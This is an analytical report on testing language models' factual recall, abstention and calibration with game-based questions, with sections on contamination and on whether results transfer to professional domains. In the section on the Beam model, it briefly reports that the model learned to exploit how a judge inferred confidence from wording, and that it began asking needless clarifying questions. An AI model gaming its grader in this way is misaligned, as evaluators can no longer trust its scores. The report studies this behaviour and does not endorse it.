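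The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's error rate is about 12% to 39%, and five answers are far too few to judge GPT-5 mini. Corvi counted replies in an invalid format as unanswered, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that a model chose to abstain. Three of the ten question types have only two options, which makes some correct answers easy to guess.

Search evidently helps with questions like these, but the test can't measure how much, because the model with search was a version of GPT-4o and the test didn't include GPT-4o without search. Corvi also points out that some answers marked wrong may come from sources that disagree with CricSheet. When a model looks up a scorecard, its answer doesn't test what it remembers.

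### When should a model decline?

A model can only recall a match total, because it can't derive the total from other facts it has learned. In this respect, match totals resemble the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument about hallucination. If a model doesn't remember the total in a closed-book test, it should decline to answer, and thinking for longer shouldn't change that.

Knowing the rules still helps a little. A model can rule out a win by 12 wickets, because a team has only ten to lose. If it knows that England batted second in the 2022 final, it can also reject the question "By how many runs did England win?", because only a team that bats first can win by runs. A model can also work out some records from others. If it remembers both teams' totals, it can add them to get the match total, which was one of Corvi's question types. A tester could ask for all three figures and check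 that they are consistent.

For a case question, declining is reasonable if the model doesn't know the rule, if the description omits a necessary fact, or if the decision belongs to the referee. None of these reasons applies when the prompt supplies the rules and all the facts, as in RuleArena. Declining there may honestly reflect how hard the problem is for the model, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks knowledge. An audit should count such abstentions separately from those on match records.

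Many closed-book case questions need both memory and reasoning. The 5.678% limit in Team C's case is arbitrary, like a cricket score, so a model has to remember it and can't work it out. But a model that knows only that the limit is near $8 million can still safely approve a first-year salary of $3 million and reject one of $12 million. At $7.9 million, it should decline to answer or report low confidence. A tester can easily vary the salary and check whether the model abstains more often near the limit.

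## Do games resist contamination?

A model can only know the 5.678% salary limit if that figure was in its training data. This complicates closed-book testing, because the model must have had a chance to learn the facts without having seen the test's answers. A reasoning test can avoid the problem by inventing rules and stating them in the question, but a knowledge audit has to use rules the model could have learned in training.

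For the Flamethrower item, whose answer is 43.75%, a page that gives the move's power as 90 is legitimate study material, while a copy of the item with its answer is contamination. A forum post that works out a similar attack is harder to classify, because a model could learn the method from it or memorize the result.

### What is already online

Players have posted many such calculations. In a thread about the damage calculator on Smogon, someone pasted its output for an Iron Valiant using Shadow Ball on a Gholdengo. The line is a complete test item with its answer, because it gives both creatures' training, the damage (266 to 314), that damage as a share of the target's hit points (84.4% to 99.6%) and the number of hits needed.

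Old pages also stay online. Azure Heights' *Flamethrower* page still lists the old power of 95, so a model's wrong answer may come from outdated training data rather than ignorance of the move.

Training data also includes the games themselves. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) found Zork, a classic text adventure, in C4, a large public collection of web text. It also found traces of the code for TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures, in a public collection of source code. Pokémon Showdown's code is public as well, so a model may have learned some of the mechanics directly from the simulator's code.

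A tester can't rule out contamination by searching for a test question's exact wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions as contamination, all of which such a search misses.

### Are there too many situations to memorise?

The usual argument is that games resist contamination because they have so many possible situations. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that training data contains Pokémon's types and damage formulas, but they put the number of possible battle states at about 10^564. Even a single attack has nearly a billion combinations of 1,025 creatures, 937 moves and 1,025 targets. Many of those aren't legal, but each legal one has many versions with different levels and stats. No website could list them all, but a generator can compute a new test item whenever the tester wants one.

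This is a good argument that models aren't recalling exact items, but it doesn't show that they work out the answers, because a model can also learn shortcuts from similar cases. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a chess model with 25 million parameters only on positions and their best moves, and it beat a chess-trained language model with 3 billion parameters on 600 checkmate puzzles. Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models, even though chess has far more positions than anyone could memorise.

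Shortcuts are less likely to produce exact damage figures, because skipping one rounding step can change the answer. But the chance that a single hit makes the target faint has only 17 possible values, so a model that can only estimate damage roughly will sometimes get it right. Asking for the lowest and highest damage is a stricter test. Some wrong answers also reveal what the model learned from. For example, the formula printed in *PokéChamp* (2025), a paper on a Pokémon-playing agent, has no rounding steps and gives about 50% for the Flamethrower item.

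The argument fails completely for small tables, because a model can memorise every entry. The type chart has 324 entries, and creatures with two types add only 2,754 more (153 pairs of types against 18 attacking types). Every entry in the chart is public, so a tester can't hold any back as a fresh sample. A model can also memorise single facts about a card, such as its cost, and the answers to the judges' quizzes once its training data includes the published answers.

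A correct answer about the type chart still shows that the model knows that entry, which is all a recall item measures. But if a developer drilled the model on the chart, its score there is weak evidence of how well it knows the rest of the game.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which a dataset is contamination-resistant only if models can answer its questions but can't improve by training on them. Generated damage items fail this standard, since a model trained on thousands of them would surely get better at them. But if the model learned the formula, it would have the knowledge that the test measures. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions as a model's internal calculations instead of as text. That would require access to the internals of every model tested, so closed models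 couldn't be tested unless their makers cooperated.

### A card game with secret cards

TCG-Bench is a new two-player trading card game created by Alrashed and colleagues. Its engine and one set of cards are public, but the official ranking uses 30 other cards that are kept private to limit contamination. If these leak, Alrashed and colleagues can replace them without changing the engine.

The game has about 3.5 legal moves per turn over about 12 turns, so a given deal can play out in only a few million ways. Its protection against contamination therefore comes from the hidden cards rather than the number of possible situations.

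Scores may not stay comparable after the cards are replaced, though Alrashed and colleagues argue that they will. In their own results, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and about 19% with the public ones against the same opponent. A new set could shift scores by as much, so the testers would have to run older models again on it.

They also measured how much exposure to a game can raise a score. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B on 2,000 records of games played by a program that picks moves by simulation, with comments on each move written by SmolLM3, and 8,000 general examples of a kind the model had already been trained on. The model's win rate rose from 16% to 30%. If each version played 600 games, as models did at each difficulty level in the main evaluation, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

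The paper never specifies which cards the 2,000 games used, so the result has two possible interpretations. If the games used the private cards, the experiment simulates a leak, and the 14-point gain is the score inflation that keeping the cards secret prevents. If they used the public cards, the result counts against TCG-Bench, because the model improved without seeing any of the private cards.

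The model may also have learned the required format. By default, the benchmark accepts a move only if it is written between two markers, and otherwise plays a random legal move. When Alrashed and colleagues accepted moves written anywhere in the reply, Qwen3-30B's win rate against a stronger opponent rose from about 5% to about 15% without any training. Training another copy of SmolLM3 on a different game in the same format would help separate the effect of learning the format from the effect of learning strategy.

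The cards are also less secret than they sound. Models receive the rules and card descriptions during the test, and some of the tested models, including Gemini and Grok, run on their companies' servers, so those companies have received the descriptions too. The paper's threat model covers an outsider who studies the public code, scrapes the website and tries to infer the cards from logs, but not the company that hosts the model. A company may promise not to train on customers' requests, but a tester can't verify that it keeps the promise. Testers can avoid the problem by running open models on their own computers.

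Checking whether a private test has leaked can also expose it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on invented rules of grammar, checked for leaks by searching Google for the full text of three rules. For two of them, Google's AI summary appeared to follow the rule instead of summarising search results, so the check had passed the rule to a language model. Searching downloaded copies of public training data is safer, but it can't cover a company's private data.

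For a knowledge audit, generated damage items need much less secrecy than cards do. A tester can keep the generator's random seed private, use each batch once and then publish it. The facts behind the items are already public.

### Does a protected test still measure knowledge?

TCG-Bench puts the card texts in the prompt, so it measures how well a model reads and plays rather than what it knows about a game. Other protections against contamination also limit, to different degrees, how well a test measures that knowledge.

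A model can't have seen questions about a card released after its training data ends. It also can't have learned the card, so in a closed-book test it should say that it doesn't know it. New content can therefore test abstention but not knowledge. If the prompt includes the card's text, the question tests reading, plus recall of any general rules the answer depends on.

The approach works better for other purposes. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), for example, regularly collects newly published text and compares how well models predict it, which doesn't require them to know any particular new fact. The main practical difficulty, as Alrashed and colleagues point out, is that the gap between publication and training is shrinking, so question sets that depend on it go out of date quickly. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that constantly renewing the questions takes a lot of effort and makes it hard to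 compare models over time.

**Invented creatures and cards.** What a question measures depends on how much the tester invents. A question that gives a new Grass-type creature's stats but leaves out the type chart and damage formula still measures knowledge of the mechanics, because the model has to know both. So does a question that gives the text of a new Magic card with trample but not the trample rule.

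A model can't know the rules of a newly invented game in advance. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests whether players can learn hidden rules by trial and error, including one under which stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. New games also need new answer keys. *GENSTRAT* (2026) generated 50 games, compared each rulebook with its engine, and had a second model rebuild each game from the rulebook alone. Despite these checks, an engine bug affected about 1% of matches.

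Even a new game may have familiar rules. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 video games for *OmniGameArena* and searched the web beforehand for their names, rules and scoring. When shown screenshots, a model recognised none of the 12, compared with 67% to 100% of the games in three older benchmarks. But it could still describe the mechanics of half of the new games, perhaps because screenshots can reveal mechanics such as running past obstacles.

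**Altered rules.** In the best-known study of this method, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether four-move chess openings were legal. It was right 88% of the time with the normal starting position, but only 54% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped places. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 correctly answered every question about where the swapped pieces started, so it had not misunderstood the change. In SET, a card game about finding three cards that match or differ in the right ways, changing the rule for one attribute cut GPT-4's accuracy from 100% to 61%.

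These results show that GPT-4's success at ordinary chess openings depended heavily on familiarity, but not that it had memorised the particular openings in the test. GPT-4 may also have seen the altered version before, because the swapped position belongs to Chess960, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls a popular, well-studied variant. Wu and colleagues found that familiar alternatives can be much easier than unfamiliar ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 82% of the time in base 8, which programmers sometimes use, and 23% of the time in base 9.

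A question that alters one rule can still test whether a model knows the others. Suppose the Flamethrower question adds that Fire does half damage to Grass in this version, and reduces the target's hit points from 170 to 42. The correct chance of fainting becomes 56.25%. The model still has to recall the move's power and the rest of the formula, and the calculation has the same number of steps. A model that ignores the rule change will answer 100%, because even the weakest hit under the real rule does 152 damage. If the question also supplied the power and the formula, it would test only reading and arithmetic.

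Renaming things is a milder change. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* gave models complete formal rules and asked for the position after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings and 52% with unrelated dictionary words. GPT-OSS 120B scored 39%, 8% and 1% in the same three conditions. The prompt always included the rules, so this tests how well models read them, but it shows how much familiar names can help.

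Models can also recognise a game that has been reworded. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reworded tic-tac-toe in several ways. When the rewording was milder, models often identified the game from its rules and could then have used memorised positions.

**Random moves from a known position.** This method keeps the real rules and makes the situation unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker used it in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), giving models 500 positions of each type below and asking for the strongest move. The table shows how often the models replied with an illegal move, with reasoning at its lowest setting.

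| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Ten random moves by each side from the start | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every row, so a model that could apply them reliably should make few illegal moves in any row. This still tests knowledge, because the models had to recall the rules themselves.

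Two details weaken the comparison. Pleiss and colleagues counted replies in invalid notation as illegal moves, and such replies make up nearly half of Claude's illegal moves but almost none of Gemini's. The positions also differ in more than familiarity, such as in the number of pieces on the board. The lowest reasoning setting shows models at their worst, since GPT-5 made fewer illegal moves and played much better in all three types of position when it reasoned more.

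The item generator already does the equivalent for Pokémon by starting from a common matchup and randomly changing the levels, stats and weather.

### A protocol for estimating contamination

Several comparisons that each change only one thing can together narrow down the causes of a high score, though no single comparison can prove contamination.

| Comparison | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|
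| Published items and fresh ones from the same generator | The model has seen the published items |
| Facts about popular and obscure creatures | It learned more about the popular ones, which is a difference in knowledge |
| Damage items on popular and obscure creatures, with all inputs supplied | It remembers finished results for the popular ones |
| Facts from before and after the training cutoff | It lacks the newer facts, as it should |
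| Damage items on old and new creatures, with all inputs supplied | It remembers finished results for the old ones |
| Items with true and altered rules | It relies on familiar results, or has trouble applying the change |

The first comparison gives the most direct evidence. Both sets have the same rules and difficulty, so apart from chance they differ only in whether the model could have seen them. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study that made this comparison for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models on a new, private set of similar problems. That study required new matching problems, whereas a game generator can produce them automatically, which leaves only the work of running the model. But the comparison can't detect whether a model remembers forum posts, because these could help with both sets.

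Comparing popular with obscure creatures helps with that, but only if the tester separates facts from calculations. Suppose a model gets 90% of damage items right for Charizard, one of the most popular creatures, and 60% for an obscure one. The model may not know the obscure creature's types and stats. The tester should then ask the same items with every input supplied. If both scores are then 90%, missing facts explained the gap. If they are 90% and 65%, the model is probably drawing on results it has seen for Charizard.

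Another check is to remove the names and keep the numbers. If replacing "Charizard" with "a Fire and Flying creature" makes the model do worse on the same calculation, the name helped. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, this comparison needs fewer items than one between different creatures.

Comparing old and new content needs similar care. When the question gives no inputs, a model should answer fewer questions correctly about creatures released after its cutoff, and the useful measure is how often it abstains. If it reliably gives correct facts from after the stated cutoff, either the cutoff is wrong or the model has looked them up. People have had less time to write about a game released a month before training ended, so a model can do poorly on that game even though it came out before the cutoff.

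A gap in performance between true and altered rules is the hardest result to interpret. The tester should check that the model understood the change, as Wu and colleagues did, and keep the calculations equally long. Even then, a model may understand a rule but fail to follow it. In the general game-playing study, Gemini 2.5 Pro made assumptions about missing rules, yet it could point out that they were missing when asked. The wrong answers are therefore more informative than the size of the gap. In the altered Flamethrower item, an answer of 100% suggests that the model used the real rule, while 50% suggests a rounding mistake.

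For a test that is already public, the tester can also ask the model to fill in a missing detail. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The check relies on the idea that a model that has memorised an item can fill in parts that nobody could infer from the rest. The models filled in such parts much less often for newly generated problems than for older benchmarks, although a pattern in some problems may have helped them guess. In a damage item, the target's hit points are a good detail to hide, and a number like 167 is better than 170 because models may guess round numbers.

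If all the gaps are near zero, there is no sign that contamination has raised the score. A model could still have memorised popular and obscure results equally well, though this seems very unlikely for generated items with unusual stats.

### Keeping the calculator out

An agent that can run the program that produced the answers doesn't need to remember them. Zhuo and colleagues gave their Pokémon agent output from a damage calculator, and *PokéChamp* describes the same approach. This is sensible for winning battles, but in an audit it would produce nearly perfect damage answers regardless of what the model knew.

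A tester can easily isolate an open model by running it on a computer with no internet connection and no tools. For a closed model, the tester should use the company's API with search and code execution switched off, rather than a chat app that may search on its own. The tester should also save a complete record of each request, including any tool calls. Karten and colleagues list tools among the five features that distinguish one agent's set-up from another's, and an audit should report tools just as explicitly.

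This still depends on the company's settings working as described. A tester can check by mixing in a few questions about last week's football results. A closed-book model should decline these, and one that gets several exact scores right has almost certainly looked them up. Altered rules provide another check. The correct answer to the Flamethrower item is 56.25%, but an unmodified calculator will return 100%.

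A test that lets a model write and run its own code offline isn't closed-book under the definition used here, but the model must still recall the formula and the inputs. Running the same items with and without code would show how many errors come from arithmetic, as long as the computer has no copy of the calculator.

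## Do results in games predict results elsewhere?

Suppose a Pokémon test finds that one model is wrong on 5% of the questions it answers and another on 15%. Someone choosing a model for tax advice might hope that the first would also do better on tax questions, or even be wrong on about 5% of them. A developer might hope that training the second model on Pokémon questions would make it more careful about taxes. All three are claims about transfer, the extent to which a result in one domain predicts results in another, but any of them can be true without the others.

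The three claims also need different evidence. To show that a ranking carries over, researchers have to test many models in both domains. To show that an error rate carries over, they also have to make the questions in the two domains equally hard. To test a claim about training, they have to compare copies of the same model, some trained on the game and some not. Cabello and colleagues warned against generalising from their Pokémon results, and later evidence supports that warning more clearly for error rates than for rankings.

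### One test in three settings

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison by asking many of the same models about a game-like world, chess positions and work on a computer terminal. They define a hallucination as a claim that is false in the reference world, which is the complete truth about the current state, what happened before and the rules by which things change. Their definition also includes a view function, which determines how much of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy, which settles which source to believe when two disagree.

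In one level, for example, a signpost has three false statements on it about a room the player can see. The conflict policy is to trust direct observation, so a model that repeats the signpost's statements is wrong. In another level, a notice board describes four sealed rooms that nobody has entered. This level tests whether the model answers that it can't tell what is inside.

The three settings are:

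- **A gridworld**, a simple world of squares with doors, keys, fire and rising water. It has 33 levels and 839 questions.
- **Chess**, with 350 questions. Most concern positions from real puzzles, which the program changes by playing 14 random legal moves.
- **A computer terminal**, with 529 questions about recorded sessions in which an AI agent attempted software tasks. The model reads up to 60,000 characters of commands and output.

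Every question requires an answer in a fixed format, so programs do all the marking. In the gridworld and chess, programs also compute the correct answers. In the terminal setting, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and the reference answers from the session records, so those answers are less reliable.

### Similar rankings, very different error rates

The questions in Liu and colleagues' "uncertainty" category test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence. Chess has no such questions, because the board shows the whole position. The table gives the error rates of the 12 models that took both of the other tests in the same version.

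| Model | Reasoning used | Gridworld | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | No | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| o3 | Yes | 0.3% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.5% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | No | 1.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 5.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 5.7% | 64.4% |
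| o3-mini | Yes | 5.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 13.2% | 63.5% |

In the terminal, GLM-5 got a third of the questions with too little evidence wrong, though its gridworld results alone would suggest that it always recognizes when the evidence is too thin. Every model's error rate was higher in the terminal than in the gridworld, by 23 to 71 percentage points, and the gridworld rate poorly predicted the size of the increase. For example, Kimi K2.6 made fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.6 in the gridworld but nearly twice as many in the terminal.

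Part of the increase comes from the researchers keeping only the terminal questions that GPT-5.4 rated 4 or 5 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 5. The terminal sessions are also long, and errors on uncertainty questions became more common as the sessions went on. A terminal test with short sessions and easier questions might have produced much lower rates. The category also tests more than abstention. "Cannot determine" is the right answer to many of its questions, but in both printed terminal examples the right answer is that the evidence contradicts the claim.

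The models' ranking carried over better than their rates. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests rank the models the same way and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Liu and colleagues don't report one, but the figures in the table give about 0.76. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The gridworld rates are also so close to zero that a few different answers could change the order at the top.

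Another problem is that the models that used reasoning could produce up to 16,384 tokens, and the others only 256. If the extra tokens helped in both settings, they would make the two rankings agree even if nothing else did. The correlation is 0.93 among the six models with reasoning and 0.60 among the six without. Six models are too few for either figure to mean much, but the agreement doesn't come only from the gap between the two groups.

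Across all categories of question, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.87 between the gridworld and the terminal, and 0.83 between chess and the terminal. But error rates again differed between settings. GPT-4o was wrong on 13% of the gridworld questions, 38% of the terminal questions and 63% of the chess questions.

Another gridworld experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on these correlations. Liu and colleagues recorded routes through 31 levels and asked models questions at points along the way, so the models read the routes without having to navigate. GPT-5.5, which had the lowest overall error rate in the main gridworld test (5.0%), was wrong 40.7% of the time on these questions. GPT-4o mini, which had the highest (28.1%), was wrong 39.8% of the time. If the ranking of the models can change this much within one gridworld, its agreement with their ranking in the terminal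 may depend on which questions the researchers used.

### Judging a text and judging one's own memory

HalluWorld also puts most of the relevant facts in the prompt, although the chess questions require a model to know how the pieces move. In the other two settings, "cannot determine" means that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. In a closed-book test, the model has to judge whether it remembers the answer, which may be a different ability.

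Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, separated the two. They trained small models on text in which a program had replaced most names of people, places and other entities with placeholders. These models learned so few facts that their closed-book answers were close to random. But when given passages from Wikipedia, they did better than ordinary models of the same design. On TriviaQA, they scored 63.4, compared with 52.8 for the ordinary models, and abstained 17% of the time rather than 10%. They were also better calibrated.

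The largest of these models had only 3 billion parameters, and no company would sell a model that knows almost nothing. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be good at judging what a text supports without knowing much. HalluWorld's rankings are therefore weak evidence of which models would do best on a closed-book Pokémon test, or of whether such a test would predict how well models answer tax questions.

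### Closed-book results by subject

Researchers have studied calibration in closed-book tests for several years. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with finding that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. A single figure for all subjects can hide differences between them, so some researchers now measure calibration by topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), for instance, plots the gap between accuracy and confidence separately for six MMLU subjects, including nutrition and computer security.

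The largest comparison across subjects is *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025). They wrote 6,000 short questions on 42 topics and told models that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. A correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one −1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. They scale the average to run from −100 to 100.

No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Each domain had 1,000 questions on average, so a score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and some of the narrower leads could be due to chance. But if a ranking in law may not identify the best model for health, a ranking from Pokémon is an even weaker basis for choosing between the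 leading models in either field.

General ability didn't reliably predict abstention either. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but of the questions each didn't get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% and Grok 4 to 64%. Larger open models generally knew more facts but weren't consistently better at abstaining. This is a reason to test abstention directly, which a game test at least does.

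Jackson and colleagues chose six domains for their economic importance and avoided trivia. None of the six covers sports or games, so their data can't show how well results in a game would predict results in those domains.

Nel included sports, but the questions are forecasts. They come from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Because they concern events after the models' training, they avoid contamination but don't measure recall. For each category, the table compares Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (lower is better) with a baseline score. The baseline gives every question in the category the same probability, equal to the share of those questions that turned out "yes".

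| Category | Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 24 | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Sports | 83 | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Crypto | 11 | 0.240 | 0.198 |

Claude's best raw Brier score was on elections, but most of those questions had the answer "no", and Claude did slightly worse on them than the constant forecast. Raw Brier scores therefore can't show whether its judgement was better in one subject than another. Every category except sports also has very few questions.

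Comparing models in this study is risky too. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave at least 50% on nearly every question. Only 40% of the questions turned out "yes", but 65% of its answers were right, so it must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer. This misreading probably accounts for much of its reported calibration error of 0.395, compared with Claude's 0.120. The same problem could distort any study across several domains if the confidence question is easier to misread in one domain than another.

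### Does skill at games predict other abilities?

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, had 13 models play six video games and compared the results with those on other benchmarks. They conclude that individual games align with core abilities of language models. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports that scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks correlated most closely with scores in Tetris and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, while scores on language benchmarks correlated with those in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game with a lot of dialogue. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compares games with 20 established benchmarks and also reports a strong link between Sokoban and mathematics and coding.

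These results are about how well models play, which may not match how well they know the rules. They also involve few models, and a correlation of 0.6 among 13 models would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Because newer, larger models tend to be better at almost everything, two tests can correlate even if they don't depend on any particular skill in common.

A correlation can also mislead if models have memorized a game's script. In the 2025 version of the Ace Attorney test, models scored higher when their output resembled transcripts published by fans. After the researchers masked names, reworded the text and required explicit reasoning, this link disappeared and the rankings followed the quality of the models' reasoning. The original scores may therefore partly have reflected memory of the script rather than skill with language.

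### Can training in one domain improve behaviour in another?

The same 2025 version reports that reinforcement learning on Sokoban and Tetris improved performance on other games. It also helped with Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The abstract of the 2026 version keeps the correlations but doesn't mention the gains from training. The gains were on planning tasks, so they don't show whether a model would become more honest about what it doesn't know.

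Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training aimed directly at abstention. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Its developers generated short closed-book questions from web documents and gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which again sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. These questions made up about 3% of the tasks in one stage of reinforcement learning.

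Beam rarely abstained at first, so the developers first trained it on worked examples, two thirds of which were abstentions. They then chose questions on which 16 attempts had earned mixed rewards, because a question that the model always answers wrongly gives it no abstentions to learn from. An earlier five-grade scheme, which also distinguished confident from hedged answers, failed because the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording.

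The training reduced wrong answers but didn't produce more right ones. Reflection AI says it "changes when the model answers, not what it knows." It also made higher reasoning effort less likely to turn abstentions into wrong answers. Of the test questions on which the model abstained at low effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before the training and 12% afterwards.

There is some evidence that the abstention training carried over to new questions. The developers trained two versions of the model and later combined them. On the 600 public questions from AA-Omniscience, the version that received the abstention training scored 10.7, the version trained mainly for coding and similar work scored 0.2, and the combined model scored 11.3. The two versions differed in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the abstention training. The training and test questions were also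 both short and factual. The developers had removed questions with false premises from the training set, and they report no results on games.

A trained habit can also spread too far. After Reflection AI trained the model on tasks that sometimes required asking the user for missing information, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers had to add penalties to stop this. A model trained to abstain on Pokémon questions might similarly start abstaining on tax questions it could have answered correctly, so an experiment has to count the right answers lost as well as the wrong answers avoided.

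There is evidence that calibration transfers between more distant subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. These models had lower calibration error on graduate-level science questions and TriviaQA than the best method that gives a single confidence estimate, although calibration outside the training domain remained difficult.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that a correction fitted on reading-comprehension questions reduced one measure of miscalibration on MMLU by 0.36, while one fitted on MMLU itself reduced it by only 0.11. Results varied a lot between models, but fitting in the same domain was evidently not always best. Fitting in a similar domain does not always work either, since Moon's conversion from TriviaQA failed on PopQA at a strict threshold.

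### Why a game might be a poor guide

Games are likely to be a better guide to how well a model knows arbitrary professional facts than to how well it handles diagnosis or legal argument. The power of the Pokémon move Flamethrower can't be worked out from other facts, and professional knowledge contains many facts like this, such as income tax brackets. Other professional knowledge is more connected. A doctor, for example, may notice a wrong dose because it conflicts with other things she knows about the drug.

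**Models have read an unusual amount about games.** They may know a rarely prescribed drug only about as well as they knew the fan-made Pokémon games, which was far less well than the official ones. Testers can reduce this difference in coverage by including obscure creatures and choosing facts that people mention about equally often online, though some of those mentions will be out of date.

Models can fail in very different ways under different rule systems. On the easiest tax problems from Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B applied 99% of the relevant rules but got 1% of the answers right. On the easiest NBA problems, it applied 43% of the relevant rules and got 40% of the answers right. The NBA answers are easier to guess, but that alone doesn't explain why the tax answers were almost always wrong. Damage questions in games also involve a lot of arithmetic. A game score that mostly reflects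 multiplication errors might predict results on tax forms but be useless for predicting knowledge of drugs. Separate recall items would show whether a model doesn't know the rules or makes mistakes in the arithmetic.

**Mistakes in a game don't matter.** Companies may train models to be more cautious about medicine than about Pokémon, which would explain why the Gemma models declined to discuss even real medicines. Stating the same penalty for wrong answers in every domain makes the comparison fairer but may not override such training. Asking for a best guess after each refusal would help show whether the model refused for some reason other than ignorance.

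I think the last two objections are the most serious for error rates, because the problems they describe could change a model's results in one domain but not in another.

### A study that could test all three claims

A brief search found no study that measures closed-book knowledge, confidence and abstention on matched questions in a game and a professional domain. Such a study could use questions about Pokémon damage, US income tax and drug dosing, because a program can compute the answers in all three. Zhou and colleagues' scripts already do this for tax.

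| | Pokémon | Income tax | Drug dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference source | Damage calculator, checked in the game | Official instructions for a named year | Official product label on a named date |
| Facts to recall | Power, type multiplier, same-type bonus | Deduction, bracket limits, rates | Dose per kilogram, maximum dose, reduction for weak kidneys |
| Facts supplied | Levels and stats | Income and family situation | Weight, age and kidney function |
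| Question | Highest possible damage | Tax owed | Largest single dose allowed |
| Unanswerable version | Omits the attacker's stat | Omits marital status | Omits the weight |

Each item would have a partner in each of the other two domains, with the same number of facts to recall and calculation steps, and a similar number of mentions in a public collection of web text. Testing a few models from outside the study could show whether the three sets are equally hard when the question supplies every fact. For dosing, the only unanswerable items should be those with a missing input, because a drug label doesn't contain every fact about the drug.

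All models would answer every item twice, without tools. The first time, they would give an answer and a confidence figure. The second time, they could abstain, and they would gain 1 point for a right answer and lose 3 for a wrong one.

A reasonable study would test 40 models from at least ten companies on 1,200 answerable and 400 unanswerable items per domain. If a model is wrong on 20% of items in both domains, about 1,100 independent items in each give an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 5 points. For unanswerable items with an error rate of 25%, about 320 are enough to show that the difference is below 10 points. The two runs would need 384,000 responses, costing about $11,500 at the prices assumed earlier, plus the cost of pharmacists' time to check the dosing items.

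The hardest part may be finding enough independent facts, because Zhou and colleagues' tax problems draw on only 31 rules. The researchers would probably have to include several tax years and state income taxes.

For rankings, the test would be the correlation between the models' penalty scores in Pokémon and in dosing. With 40 models, a correlation of at least 0.71 would put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 0.5. Adding the Pokémon score to a general ability score should also improve predictions of dosing scores for models from companies left out of the analysis. Otherwise, the Pokémon score would only be an indirect measure of general ability.

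Including tax makes a low correlation easier to interpret. If tax results predict dosing results well and Pokémon results don't, the game is a poor substitute for a professional subject. If neither does, predicting from one domain to another is hard, and a different game probably wouldn't help.

A model would pass on error rates if its rates in Pokémon and dosing were within 5 points of each other on answerable items and within 10 on unanswerable ones. Error rates would count as transferring if at least 36 of the 40 models passed. That seems unlikely because every model's rate rose by more than 20 points in HalluWorld, although matching the questions for difficulty should narrow the gap.

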